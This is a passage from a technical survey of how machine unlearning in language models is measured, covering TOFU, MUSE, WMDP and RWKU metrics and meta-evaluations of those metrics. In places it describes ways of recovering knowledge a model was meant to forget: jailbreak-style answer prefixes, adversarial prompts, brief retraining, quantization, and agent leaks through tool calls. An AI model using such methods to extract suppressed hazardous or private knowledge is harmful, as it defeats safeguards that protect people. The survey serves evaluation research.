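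Block and colleagues found the same effect with UNDIAL on the 10% split and published all nine numbers. Model utility, the harmonic mean of those numbers, rose from 0.637 to 0.697, largely because the model gave higher probabilities to right answers about real authors and general facts. For real authors, the probability rose from 0.409 to 0.504, which alone would lift utility to 0.658. The model's written answers did not improve, and the harmonic mean of the three ROUGE scores fell from 0.948 to 0.927. Kim and colleagues argue that a rise in utility must be an artefact, because unlearning only removes information. That is a little too strong, since many methods keep training on the retain set and could in principle improve a model, but the ROUGE scores show no improvement here.

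Both teams now prefer to measure utility by ROUGE alone. Block and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the three ROUGE scores under a new name, while Kim and colleagues take the ordinary average and still call it model utility. The TOFU tables of Kim and colleagues and those of Zhang and colleagues use the same heading for the same type of model, but the values are around 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other.

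The change can also alter the ranking. On the 5% split, Block and colleagues' own method scores below SimNPO, a variant of NPO, under the original definition (0.612 vs. 0.653) and well above it under the new one (0.900 vs. 0.786). They have an obvious interest in the second result, but their figures support it. Their method deliberately flattens the model's probabilities. This cut the probability of the retained answers from 0.991 to 0.415 but hardly changed the ROUGE score on those answers.

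When a model has to unlearn real knowledge, the retain set is everything else it learned, and the evaluator has to choose a sample. Maini and colleagues expected a suitable retain set to be as hard to find as the forget set. If a model unlearns virology, the evaluator could test it on nearby biology, general science or writing code, and each choice would give a different utility score.

### Privacy leakage in MUSE

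MUSE adds a score for whether an outsider could tell that the forget set had been in the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker exploits the fact that a model's loss (its prediction error) tends to be lower on text from its training data. Lee and colleagues run such an attack on the forget set and on a holdout set, which is similar text that the model has never seen. They then compare the attack's AUC for the unlearned model with its AUC for the retain model:

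Privacy leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retain) / AUC_retain.

The signs that Lee and colleagues describe follow if the AUC is the chance that a random forget-set text has a higher loss than a random holdout text. For a retain model, it should be about 0.5, because both texts are new to the model. If the unlearned model's AUC is 0.2, the score is −60%, and the forget set's losses are still suspiciously low. If the AUC is 0.8, the score is +60%, and the method has pushed the losses so high that they also reveal which texts it was meant to remove.

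The holdout set has to resemble the forget set in every way except that the model never saw it. Lee and colleagues achieved this for news by dividing the articles at random. Someone checking what a model learned about King in its original training would have to find text about him that the model never saw. That text would most likely be recent articles, which differ from the older ones in date and subject. Lee and colleagues note that such differences can move the retain model's AUC away from 0.5, so they correct for this by using its actual AUC in the formula.

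Without a retain model, nobody knows how large the correction should be. If the retain model's AUC would have been 0.7, a perfectly unlearned model would also get 0.7, but a team that assumed 0.5 would calculate a leakage of +40% and reject the model. The team would make a worse error by accepting a model with an AUC of 0.5, which would get a perfect 0% when its true score is −29% and the forget set is still detectable.

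Two results from Zhang and colleagues show how much the baseline matters. On MUSE's news half, one method had a leakage of 103.7% in absolute value, which is possible under the formula only if the retain model's AUC is below 0.5. On TOFU's 1% split, Llama 3.2 3B scored 18.6% before it was trained on any of the invented authors, so a score of that size does not necessarily mean that anything has leaked. Because Zhang and colleagues report only absolute values, readers also cannot tell whether a method removed too little or too much.

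### Multiple-choice accuracy in WMDP

WMDP's score is the share of four-option questions that a model answers correctly. Evaluators usually treat 25%, the score expected from random guessing, as complete forgetting. Measuring forgetting by accuracy is still common practice. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), for example, uses accuracy on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions.

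If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy a is k + (1 − k)/4, so

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, RMU lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on biosecurity from 64.7% to 45.2%. By this formula, the share of answers the model knew fell from 53% to 27%, or by about half.

The formula assumes that a model without the knowledge would guess at random. But multiple-choice questions often contain clues, such as a right option that is longer or more carefully qualified than the others, and general biology may be enough to rule out an option or two. If such clues gave away the answers to 30% of the questions, a model with no hazardous knowledge would score 0.3 + 0.7/4, or 47.5%, and RMU's 45.2% would be consistent with complete forgetting. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the floor, the score of a model without the knowledge, is 25%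 or higher. A team can find some of the clues by showing a model the options without the question, but measuring the true floor requires a model that never learned the subject.

A benchmark score is less precise when several questions draw on the same fact. WMDP has 1,273 biosecurity questions. If they were all independent, an accuracy of 25% would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If they came in groups of five, and a model always got a whole group right or wrong, the standard error would be 2.7 points. Overlap would also undermine a test for suppressed knowledge in which the evaluator retrains the model on some of the questions and checks whether its accuracy recovers on the rest. If the two sets share facts, the retraining may simply teach the model those facts again.

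A model can also score 25% because it can no longer do multiple-choice tests at all. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a method called PDU lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 24.3%. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that evaluators use to check general knowledge, from 58.5% to 24.3%. The drop on MMLU reveals the damage in this case, but a second multiple-choice exam can miss damage to other abilities.

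Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested twelve unlearning methods on WMDP's biosecurity questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-form answers. They scored each free-form answer by whether it implied the original model's answer, which assumes that the original answer was correct. RMU and NPO could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but differ considerably on free-form answers. In one example, models treated with either method chose a wrong option, which WMDP counts as successful forgetting, but wrote nonsense when given no options.

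In the same comparison, NPO and RMU did about equally well on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse when the model had to follow instructions or work through school mathematics. Methods that teach refusal look weak on WMDP, perhaps because a model that has learned to say "I don't know" must still pick an option and may well pick the right one. Some of these methods did far better on free-form answers. Whether that is a success depends on whether the evaluator wants the model to lack the knowledge or to withhold it.

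Fan and colleagues found a similar problem in tests of robustness. After quantization, some unlearned models scored even lower on WMDP, but their accuracy on MMLU dropped by considerably more. Compression is therefore more likely to have made them worse at everything than to have strengthened the unlearning.

### RWKU's probes

Jin and colleagues wrote 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items and 2,879 direct questions for RWKU, in addition to its adversarial prompts. According to *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), a lower ROUGE-L score is better on items about the people to be forgotten, and a higher score is better on items about neighbouring subjects.

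Jin and colleagues kept only questions that existing models could answer, so the knowledge is known to be present at the starting score. Without a retain model, there is no measured score for a model that lacks the knowledge, and that score is unlikely to be zero. Before any fine-tuning on TOFU, Llama 2 7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on questions about the invented authors, and the smaller Phi-1.5 had 0.44, though neither could have known the answers. This is probably because TOFU's answers repeat many words from the questions.

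Suppose unlearning lowers the score for King from 0.80 to 0.30. If a model that had never read about him would score 0.36, the method has overshot, perhaps by teaching the unlearned model to refuse. If the model that had never read about him would score 0.10, more than a quarter of the original gap between the two models remains. RWKU's answers may be shorter than TOFU's and give less credit for repeated words, but without a retain model this is a judgement.

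RWKU also includes membership inference attacks, where a higher score is supposed to show that the model has retained the knowledge. Unlike MUSE, RWKU has no retain model for comparison, so an evaluator can see only whether the score went up or down.

### Where the evaluator looks

All of these scores depend on a model's direct response to a question or a text. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents that reason in steps, use tools and look things up. They hid personal details in the model's weights, its prompt or a searchable database, then checked six places where a detail might surface: the written reasoning, the tool calls, the tools' results, the retrieved passages, the final answer and a requested summary. In one case, a filter kept a man's date of birth out of the final answer, but the full date still appeared in the database's result.

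When the detail was in the prompt or the database, the agent leaked it on 22–86% of queries, while tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE detected no leak. A good TOFU score therefore doesn't guarantee that a whole product won't leak, but this is little evidence against the score itself, since Maini and colleagues designed it for knowledge in the weights. The results for details in the weights are more relevant. Yu and colleagues tried twenty published methods and found none that demonstrably removed the details. In many of these cases an ordinary question revealed the detail, so a test of the final answer would have caught the failure too.

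Yu and colleagues count a query as leaked if the detail appears in any of the six places. If each place leaked on 10% of queries, independently of the others, the combined rate would be 47%, so rates from K-Bench are not comparable with rates from a test that checks only the answer. Yu and colleagues also object that TOFU and MUSE count a refusal as forgetting. This is true of MUSE's questions, which are scored on the model's written answers, but less clearly true of TOFU's forget quality, which uses the probabilities of fixed answers. A model can refuse and still give the true answer a much higher probability than the false ones.

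### Different constructs under one name

Yoon and colleagues argue that the shared word "unlearning" obscures differences in what these benchmarks measure. TOFU's forget quality measures similarity to a retain model, which fits their strict definition. MUSE fits it only partly, because its privacy score uses the retain model but its ROUGE scores are simply considered better when they are lower. RWKU measures how well suppression holds up against various prompts, and WMDP measures how far an ability has declined. Some later papers use TOFU without the retain model and count any failure to give the right answer as forgetting, so even a single benchmark can be used to measure two different things.

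They argue that this matters in practice because researchers improve whatever the benchmark measures. If it rewards missing answers, methods that block answers will rank highest. Their example is a developer who trained a model on mathematical reasoning problems without permission and must now remove their influence. A model that refused to answer those problems would pass a test made of them, but would keep any general mathematical skill it had gained from them.

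Safety researchers can reasonably object that matching a retain model is the wrong goal for WMDP, which Li and colleagues created to reduce malicious use. A retain model trained without certain virology papers might still work out much of their content, which would make it a perfect result by the strict definition but dangerous. Conversely, a model that reliably fails to help an attacker is a success even if no retain model would behave that way. Yoon and colleagues accept that such aims matter in practice, but want researchers to judge them by standards specific to those aims.

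Because of this disagreement, people can interpret the same score differently. Suppose an unlearned model gets 40% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and a model trained without the forget set would have got 45%. Someone who has to delete the data would conclude that the unlearning went too far, while someone worried about weapons would note that the model still scores well above chance. The person worried about weapons would also need evidence that an attacker cannot restore the knowledge. Fan and colleagues found that retraining on part of the forget set undid more of the unlearning than training on unrelated tasks did, and a multiple-choice score taken before retraining would not reveal this.

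| Score | What it presupposes | What happens for real pretrained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio (TOFU) | Wrong answers that are as plausible as the right one without the knowledge; answers of similar length | Related knowledge can favour the right answer, so a ratio below 1 need not mean that the target knowledge remains |
| Forget quality (TOFU) | A retain model; the same number of questions wherever the same threshold applies | Usually impossible to compute, because no retain model exists |
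| Model utility (TOFU) | A known retain set; probabilities that rise only when the model becomes more useful | The evaluator must choose what to test, and the score can rise while answers get worse |
| Privacy leakage (MUSE) | A retain model; unseen text that otherwise resembles the forget set | Unseen text tends to be newer, and the correction for that is unknown |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (WMDP) | Random guessing by a model without the knowledge; an intact ability to take the test | Computable, but the true floor may be well above 25%, and damage can look like forgetting |
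| ROUGE on probes (RWKU) | A known score for a model without the knowledge | Computable, but only the starting level is known, so it is unclear how low the score should go |

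## How the metrics are themselves tested, and on what data

An evaluator can test a metric by examining its assumptions one by one, or by applying it to models whose true state is known and checking whether the result is correct. Researchers call the second approach meta-evaluation. The main meta-evaluations for language models use TOFU, where models with a known state are easy to make.

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) compared five metrics on models that had unlearned part of TOFU. The researchers scored each model before and after attacking it. The attacks were prompts designed to get round a refusal, decoding of the internal states, brief retraining, and random changes to 5% of the tokens in the target text. They considered a metric robust if its scores before and after an attack had a strong linear correlation, and extraction strength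 was the most robust by this measure.

Some bad metrics can meet this criterion. If retraining raised every model's score by 0.4, the correlation would be perfect, even if every model had contained hidden knowledge. A metric of how fluently a model writes could also pass. The team conceded that the unlearning method, rather than the metric, may cause an unstable score, and that the two causes are hard to tell apart.

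### Sixty models with a known history

Dorna and colleagues added the missing check by training 30 models with a set of target facts and 30 without them. All 60 started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters. The target facts were TOFU's largest forget set, 400 questions about 20 fictional authors.

Of the models with the facts, ten trained on the original questions and answers, ten on paraphrased answers, and ten on biographies written by another model. The models without the facts all trained on data about TOFU's other 180 authors. Ten trained only on that data, ten also trained on wrong answers to the 400 questions, and ten also trained on biographies of real celebrities. Each group of ten combined five learning rates with two stopping points. The variety is meant to catch metrics that respond to the format of the training data. For example, a model trained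 on wrong answers had TOFU's questions in its training data, but not the facts.

Faithfulness is the AUC with which a metric separates the two sets of 30 models. Dorna and colleagues also recorded the threshold that classified the 60 models most accurately, for use in their robustness tests.

For those tests they used about 400 further models, which had learned the facts and then gone through one of eight unlearning methods. In the first test, they retrained each unlearned model on the forget set for one pass and did the same to a retain model. Both should learn the facts at a similar speed if the unlearned model has really lost them. With scores arranged so that a higher value means more knowledge, robustness to retraining is

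R = min(rise in the retain model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, 1).

If the retain model goes from 0.1 to 0.4 and the unlearned model from 0.1 to 0.7, R is 0.5. Both models start with the same score on the metric, but the unlearned model recovers twice as fast.

In the second test, they compressed the unlearned models to 4-bit precision. Compression adds no information, so a score that rises afterwards suggests that the metric had missed some knowledge. Robustness to compression is

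Q = min(score before / score after, 1).

The published formula reverses "before" and "after", apparently by mistake, because as printed it would give full marks to a metric whose score rose.

Each metric was tested only on models that it classified as unlearned and that had lost no more than 20% of their utility, so the set of models differed between metrics.

A metric's robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R, and its overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. The harmonic mean was meant to prevent success on one criterion from making up for failure on the other. This works less well than it might because a useless metric has a faithfulness score (AUC) of 0.5, not 0. A metric that gave every model practically the same score could have near-perfect robustness, and its overall score would then be about 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

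### Results for twelve metrics

Extraction strength had the highest overall score. To compute it, an evaluator gives the model a question and the first k tokens of the correct answer, then lets it continue with whatever token it considers most likely. If k is the smallest number of tokens after which the model completes the answer exactly, and the answer has T tokens, then

Extraction strength = 1 − k/T.

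Suppose the ten-token answer is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa". A model that produces it from the question alone scores 1. A model that has no information about her might need the first nine tokens to guess the last from the earlier part of the name, and would score 0.1. Because the evaluator supplies the opening words, a model that would have phrased the answer differently can still score well.

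| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression (Q) | Retraining (R) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ZLib attack | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
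| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Min-K attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| LOSS attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Min-K++ attack | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Exact memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the correct tokens before each one. The two paraphrased metrics use a reworded answer, and jailbreak ROUGE starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:". The four attacks in the table are membership inference attacks, which differ in how they use the model's prediction error.

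The version of the truth ratio in which a higher value means more knowledge separated the 60 models best. But it did badly under retraining, because many models that had passed on this metric recovered the facts much faster than the retain model learned them. Most of the membership inference attacks were also faithful but fragile. Three of the four attacks scored no higher overall than 0.67, which a useless metric could get.

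Some of the differences in faithfulness are too small to mean much. With 30 models of each kind, an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because half the models are later versions of the other half. The truth ratio (0.95), two of the attacks (0.93) and extraction strength (0.92) could easily rank in that order by chance. The gap between extraction strength and ROUGE is more convincing.

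All these results come from one forget set and one small model. Dorna and colleagues hoped that people could use metrics validated on their models with more confidence in real cases. That seems reasonable for another set of invented facts taught to a similar model, but applying the metrics to knowledge of Stephen King or virology requires much more extrapolation. The twelve metrics also leave out TOFU's forget quality and WMDP's multiple-choice accuracy. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that their findings need extending to other setups and that the existing benchmarks may not reflect how models really learn and forget.

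A metric can fail to transfer even between two benchmarks that both use fine-tuning. Answers in MUSE are typically a word or so, whereas answers in TOFU are whole sentences. If a model answers a TOFU question with "The author's full name is John Smith" when the correct name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa, it still has five of the seven words right and gets a ROUGE recall of 0.71. If the correct answer were only the name, the same wrong name would score 0. Extraction strength can only be 1 or 0 for a one-token answer, so it measures only whether the model gives the right answer.

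### From metrics to a ranking of methods

Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on forgetting, privacy and utility. The forgetting score combined extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and paraphrased probability, their four best knowledge metrics. The privacy score measured how closely each unlearned model resembled the retain model under the four membership inference attacks, and the utility score covered general usefulness and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three.

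SimNPO ranked first with 0.53, and gradient difference ranked last with less than 0.01. Without the privacy score, gradient difference rose to first with 0.87, and SimNPO fell to sixth with 0.49.

Gradient difference had pushed the model's knowledge scores far below those of the retain model, which had never seen the facts. The unlearned model's forgetting score was 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the retain model. The reversal therefore reflects the disagreement about whether unlearning should produce a model that matches the retain model or only remove the answers, and a more faithful metric of knowledge would not settle it.

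The choice of settings also affected the results. The team ran 27 trials of each method with different settings and picked the best by forgetting and utility alone, since a developer would normally have no retain model to compute the privacy score with. This favours settings that make the model forget too much, which then score badly on privacy.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Most of these metrics depend on a model's output text or the probability it assigns to a given answer. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes a metric that instead uses the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. This Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) runs from 0, for intact knowledge, to 1, for knowledge erased to the level of a retain model.

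The method is activation patching: a researcher copies hidden states from one model into another while the second model processes a text, then sees how its predictions change. UDS uses the unlearned model, the retain model and the full model, which is the one that learned all the facts and has not unlearned anything. For an answer that contains the phrase "historical fiction", the steps are as follows:

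1. The full model reads the question and the answer, and the evaluator records the logarithm of the probability that it gives to each token of "historical fiction".
2. At one layer, the evaluator replaces the full model's hidden states with the retain model's, at the positions where the model predicts those tokens. The average fall in log-probability is Δ_retain. The evaluator repeats this for every layer and keeps the layers where the fall is greater than 0.05, since these are the ones that seem to carry the knowledge.
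3. The evaluator does the same with the unlearned model's hidden states, which gives Δ_unlearned for each layer.
4. For each layer, the evaluator divides Δ_unlearned by Δ_retain and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. The score for the question is the average of these ratios, weighted by Δ_retain.
5. The score for the model is the average over all questions.

In symbols, the score for one question is

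UDS = Σ Δ_retain × clip(Δ_unlearned / Δ_retain, 0, 1) / Σ Δ_retain,

where the sums run over the layers kept in step 2.

If the unlearned model's hidden states still contain the fact, the full model should be able to read it from them, and its prediction should hardly suffer. In one case, the unlearned model had been trained to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retain model's hidden states lowered the log-probability by 1.299, which cuts the typical probability of a token to 27% of its original value. The unlearned model's hidden states lowered it by only 0.299, to 74%. The ratio of the two drops is 0.23, so most of the knowledge at that layer was still usable. The score for the whole question was 0.21.

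A simpler internal metric, the logit lens, gave 0.80 for the same question. It converts each layer's hidden states directly into word probabilities, using the full model's final step. Lee, Kim and Jo think this direct reading failed because unlearning had changed the form of the hidden states, although the full model's remaining layers could still decode them.

They also tested the scale of UDS, using models trained without 10%, 50% or 100% of the target authors. The 1-billion-parameter models scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, and models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results. The last score is 1 by construction, because that model is the retain model used as the reference. The other two scores are good evidence that UDS can estimate what share of the facts a model has never seen, but weaker evidence that it can measure partial unlearning. Each model had either seen an author or not,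 so an average of scores near 0 and near 1 would be about right even if UDS could not reliably score a half-erased fact.

Lee, Kim and Jo then repeated the meta-evaluation with 20 metrics, again with 30 models that had the facts and 30 that did not, on the same TOFU forget set and the same Llama model. UDS had the highest faithfulness, 0.971, followed by the truth ratio at 0.947. This means that of the 900 possible pairs of a model that has the facts and one that does not, UDS put about 26 in the wrong order and the truth ratio about 48. The best threshold for UDS was 0.77, which the team suggests as a reference point for classifying a model as erased. UDS also had the highest robustness, 0.932.

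The test may favor UDS, because some of the models without the facts were trained in much the same way as the retain model that UDS uses for comparison. But using a retain model does not guarantee a good result on the test. When the team rescaled the four membership inference attacks by the retain model's score, the attacks' faithfulness hardly changed.

### A metric that can be computed on any data

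Lee, Kim and Jo call UDS "dataset-invariant", meaning that an evaluator can apply it to a new forget set without extra training or changes to the method. This describes how the score is computed, not whether a score of 0.77 separates the same two kinds of model on every dataset. They tested UDS only on TOFU, and list that among its limitations.

UDS can produce a score on a new dataset without that score being accurate. Its accuracy might depend on where a model stores a fact, how many documents the fact came from and how long the answer is. Tests within TOFU showed no consistent effect from the length of the key phrase, but it is unclear whether the score works for answers that need several steps of reasoning.

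The mix of question types in a benchmark can change a model's average score. One model that had learned to say "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes/no questions and less than 0.05 on every other type. Its average was 0.076 because only 21 of the 361 questions in that analysis were yes/no. The same scores would average about 0.33 on a benchmark where half the questions were yes/no.

For real knowledge, the more obvious obstacle is that UDS needs a retain model. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest leaving out step 2 and averaging Δ_unlearned over all layers and questions. On their 150 unlearned models, this produced almost the same ranking as the full method, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But the result no longer runs from 0 to 1, so the 0.77 threshold no longer applies, and an evaluator can say only that one model seems to have lost more knowledge than another.

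The shortened version also has no upper limit on scores. The complete method caps scores at 1, so a damaged model whose hidden states the full model cannot use can at most tie with a perfectly unlearned one. Without the cap, the damaged model could score higher. This evidently did not change the ranking much on TOFU. It is harder to say whether it would on WMDP, because the 0.994 comes from TOFU, where a retain model was available for the comparison.

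### Two verdicts on the same data

Dorna and colleagues tested the same twelve metrics as Lee, Kim and Jo, on the same forget set and the same type of model, so their results should agree closely. The rank correlation between their results is about 0.97 for faithfulness but only about 0.43 for the overall scores.

Extraction strength ranked first among the twelve metrics both times, scoring 0.85 and then 0.875. The truth ratio fell from joint third (0.73) to ninth (0.54). Paraphrased ROUGE fell further, from 0.72 to 0.21, and ranked last, while plain probability rose from joint fifth to second. Since the faithfulness results were so similar, the difference must come mainly from robustness.

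Lee, Kim and Jo had changed the formulas. They objected that the original ones penalise a score only when it suggests that knowledge has come back. If compression damages a model's writing and its ROUGE score falls, the metric still gets full marks for stability. They replaced the formulas with symmetric versions:

Q = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

R = 1 − |rise in unlearned − rise in retain| / (|rise in unlearned| + |rise in retain|)

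Q is now 0.67 whether compression doubles a score from 0.1 to 0.2 or halves it from 0.2 to 0.1. The original formula gives 0.5 for the doubling and 1 for the halving.

For the failures that the original formulas were designed to catch, the new versions are more lenient, because they turn an old value of q into 2q/(1 + q), which is always at least as large. This change cannot explain all the differences in scores. The LOSS attack's score under compression rose from 0.48 to 0.94, but if both teams averaged over models, the new formula alone could not have raised an old average of 0.48 above 0.65. Paraphrased ROUGE's score under retraining fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute this fall to unlearned models recovering far faster than the retain model learned, but in such cases the new formula should have raised the score.

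Differences between the two collections of unlearned models are the most likely explanation for the rest. Both teams used the same eight unlearning methods but with different settings. For the compression test, Dorna and colleagues kept only models unlearned at a low learning rate, because compression undoes their unlearning most easily. The later study also included models unlearned at higher rates.

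A robustness score therefore depends on both the metric and the models it was tested on. Almost any metric would look robust if every model had really lost the facts, but if the models retained the facts and suppressed them, a metric would need to detect them despite that particular kind of suppression. A team using new data would have different models and different facts to relearn, so there is little reason to expect the truth ratio to rank third, ninth or anywhere in between. The evidence for extraction strength is better, since it came out ahead in 2024 and again in both of these studies, but all three comparisons used TOFU.

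The rankings of unlearning methods also differed. Lee, Kim and Jo included privacy when they chose the best settings for each method. AltPO, which trains a model to prefer plausible invented answers, then came first with 0.78. In the earlier study it had scored 0.15, mostly because its privacy score was 0.06 rather than 0.95. Adding UDS to the privacy score swapped the ranks of NPO and SimNPO.

### Beyond TOFU

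*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) later applied the design of Dorna and colleagues to different data, with models trained on correct facts, wrong answers or unrelated biographies. It tested 13 metrics with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The target facts came from MLLMU, a benchmark of questions about people shown in pictures.

BLEU, a measure of word overlap that neither TOFU study had included, came first with 0.95. ROUGE, which had been eighth of twelve in the first TOFU study, was second with 0.92. Extraction strength was not among the 13. Seven metrics appear in all three studies:

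| Metric | Faithfulness, TOFU 2025 | Faithfulness, TOFU 2026 | Faithfulness, MLLMU 2026 | Retraining, TOFU 2025 | Retraining, TOFU 2026 | Retraining, MLLMU 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| LOSS attack | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Min-K attack | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| ZLib attack | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
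| Probability | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Min-K++ attack | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

The faithfulness results were the ones that stayed stable between the TOFU studies, but they did not carry over to MLLMU. The truth ratio was the most faithful of the seven metrics on TOFU, but it fell behind probability and ROUGE on MLLMU, where it also no longer showed any weakness under retraining.

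These results don't establish that the truth ratio is robust. In the same paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the model trained on all the facts was barely better than the retain model at answering questions about them. It filled in 13.5% of the blanks correctly, against 12.5% for the retain model, and their ROUGE scores were 0.24 and 0.21. If the models had learned so little, there may have been little for retraining to bring back. The scores for compression are also not comparable with those from TOFU, because Chen and colleagues apply the formula to a score for forgetting instead of a score for knowledge. If knowledge rises from 0.1 to 0.2, forgetting falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and Q is 0.89 rather than 0.5. The tests also differ in model, data and the use of images, so we can't tell which change moved a metric up or down.

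The models also learned the facts in MLLMU through fine-tuning. This may matter a great deal, because *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that models of this type forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published meta-evaluation with known-truth models on MUSE, WMDP or RWKU. The main obstacle for MUSE, which has retain models, is the work involved, while for WMDP and RWKU it is the lack of such models.

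Researchers have partly checked the metrics on these benchmarks. On the biology questions in WMDP, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that ordinary accuracy hardly distinguished methods that differed widely under adversarial prompts meant to extract the knowledge. On RWKU, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) replaced ROUGE with a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. The judge agreed with human readers, and the ranking of methods changed. This is good evidence that ROUGE had marked some answers wrongly, but it doesn't show whether a model that answers wrongly has lost the knowledge, which is what the 60 models were used to test.

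Those 60 models leave a gap because none had been through unlearning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes unlearned models whose TOFU scores for probability, ROUGE and the truth ratio fell almost to zero while their answers restated the sensitive information in other words. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) offers a test that looks for such failures directly. The test is meant to show that a metric is wrong, and the paper says that passing it does not prove a metric right.

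*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu et al., 2025) proposes different criteria. A metric should work without a retain model, because anyone who had one could use it instead of unlearning. It should give its best value to a retain model and its worst to a model that has unlearned nothing. It should also stay stable when the developer later fine-tunes the model on unrelated data or makes it unlearn something else, a test that is closer to everyday use than retraining on the forget set.

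Miao and colleagues' own metric replaces the retain model with the original open model, before any fine-tuning, and uses a separate set of questions to correct for what the fine-tuning changed. This is a sensible substitute when a company has fine-tuned a public model on private records, which is the case they have in mind. They argue that pretraining data is mostly public and rarely leads to deletion requests. The substitute doesn't work when the knowledge to be removed is about Stephen King or virology, because the original model already has that knowledge.

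## Facts taught by fine-tuning and facts learned in pretraining

Researchers have checked unlearning metrics almost entirely on models that learned the target facts in a short fine-tuning run. But models learn about Stephen King and virology in pretraining, the long first phase of training on a huge corpus. When a model learned a fact is separate from whether the fact is true, although people often describe this difference as one between invented and real facts.

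### Invented or real, fine-tuned or pretrained

| | Taught by fine-tuning | Learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | TOFU's authors | Harry Potter, in most released models |
| Real | MUSE's news articles | RWKU's famous people; WMDP's hazardous fields |

The two distinctions are easy to confuse because they nearly coincide in existing benchmarks. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* lists eight earlier benchmarks for models that take both images and text. Six of them teach the facts by fine-tuning, and five of those six use invented facts. The exception, OFFSIDE, teaches models about 80 real people.

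Researchers can teach real facts by fine-tuning if the facts are recent enough. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) gave models further training on news published after the models' original training data ends, and on articles about invented creatures called Geminon. One news question is who the match referee was when India played Pakistan at cricket in September 2025. The team checked that models scored near chance on both kinds of fact before the training and much better after it, which shows that the training supplied the knowledge. They built the benchmark to test privacy-protecting methods, but the same procedure would work for an unlearning benchmark.

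Harry Potter is fictional, but most models learned about him in pretraining. The Who's Harry Potter method (2023) was designed to remove this knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger note that other researchers later recovered information from the treated model in several ways, including by simply changing the format of the questions. A single case can't show how hard such knowledge is to remove in general, but the fictional subject evidently did not make it easy here. MUSE fine-tunes models on the novels, so its Harry Potter facts count as taught by fine-tuning.

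### What else changes with the training phase

TOFU and RWKU differ in several ways at once, and comparing them does not separate the effects of those differences. The facts in RWKU appeared in training more often, in more varied wording, alongside more other facts, and mostly not as questions and answers. Researchers have varied some of these factors one at a time.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) asked whether frequency also makes a fact harder to unlearn. They trained small models (20 to 210 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of those people. Biographies of one sixth of the people appeared ten times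 as often as the others. Although these facts are invented, the models learned them in their only phase of training, so the facts belong with Harry Potter in the table.

Krishnan and colleagues then trained the models to unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent or the rare people. After the smallest model unlearned people's employers by gradient ascent, it scored below 20% on those questions for both groups. But when the researchers gave it the opening of a biography and let it complete the employer's name, it still scored about 20 percentage points higher for frequent people than for rare people. An evaluator who only asked questions would have concluded that the model had forgotten both groups equally.

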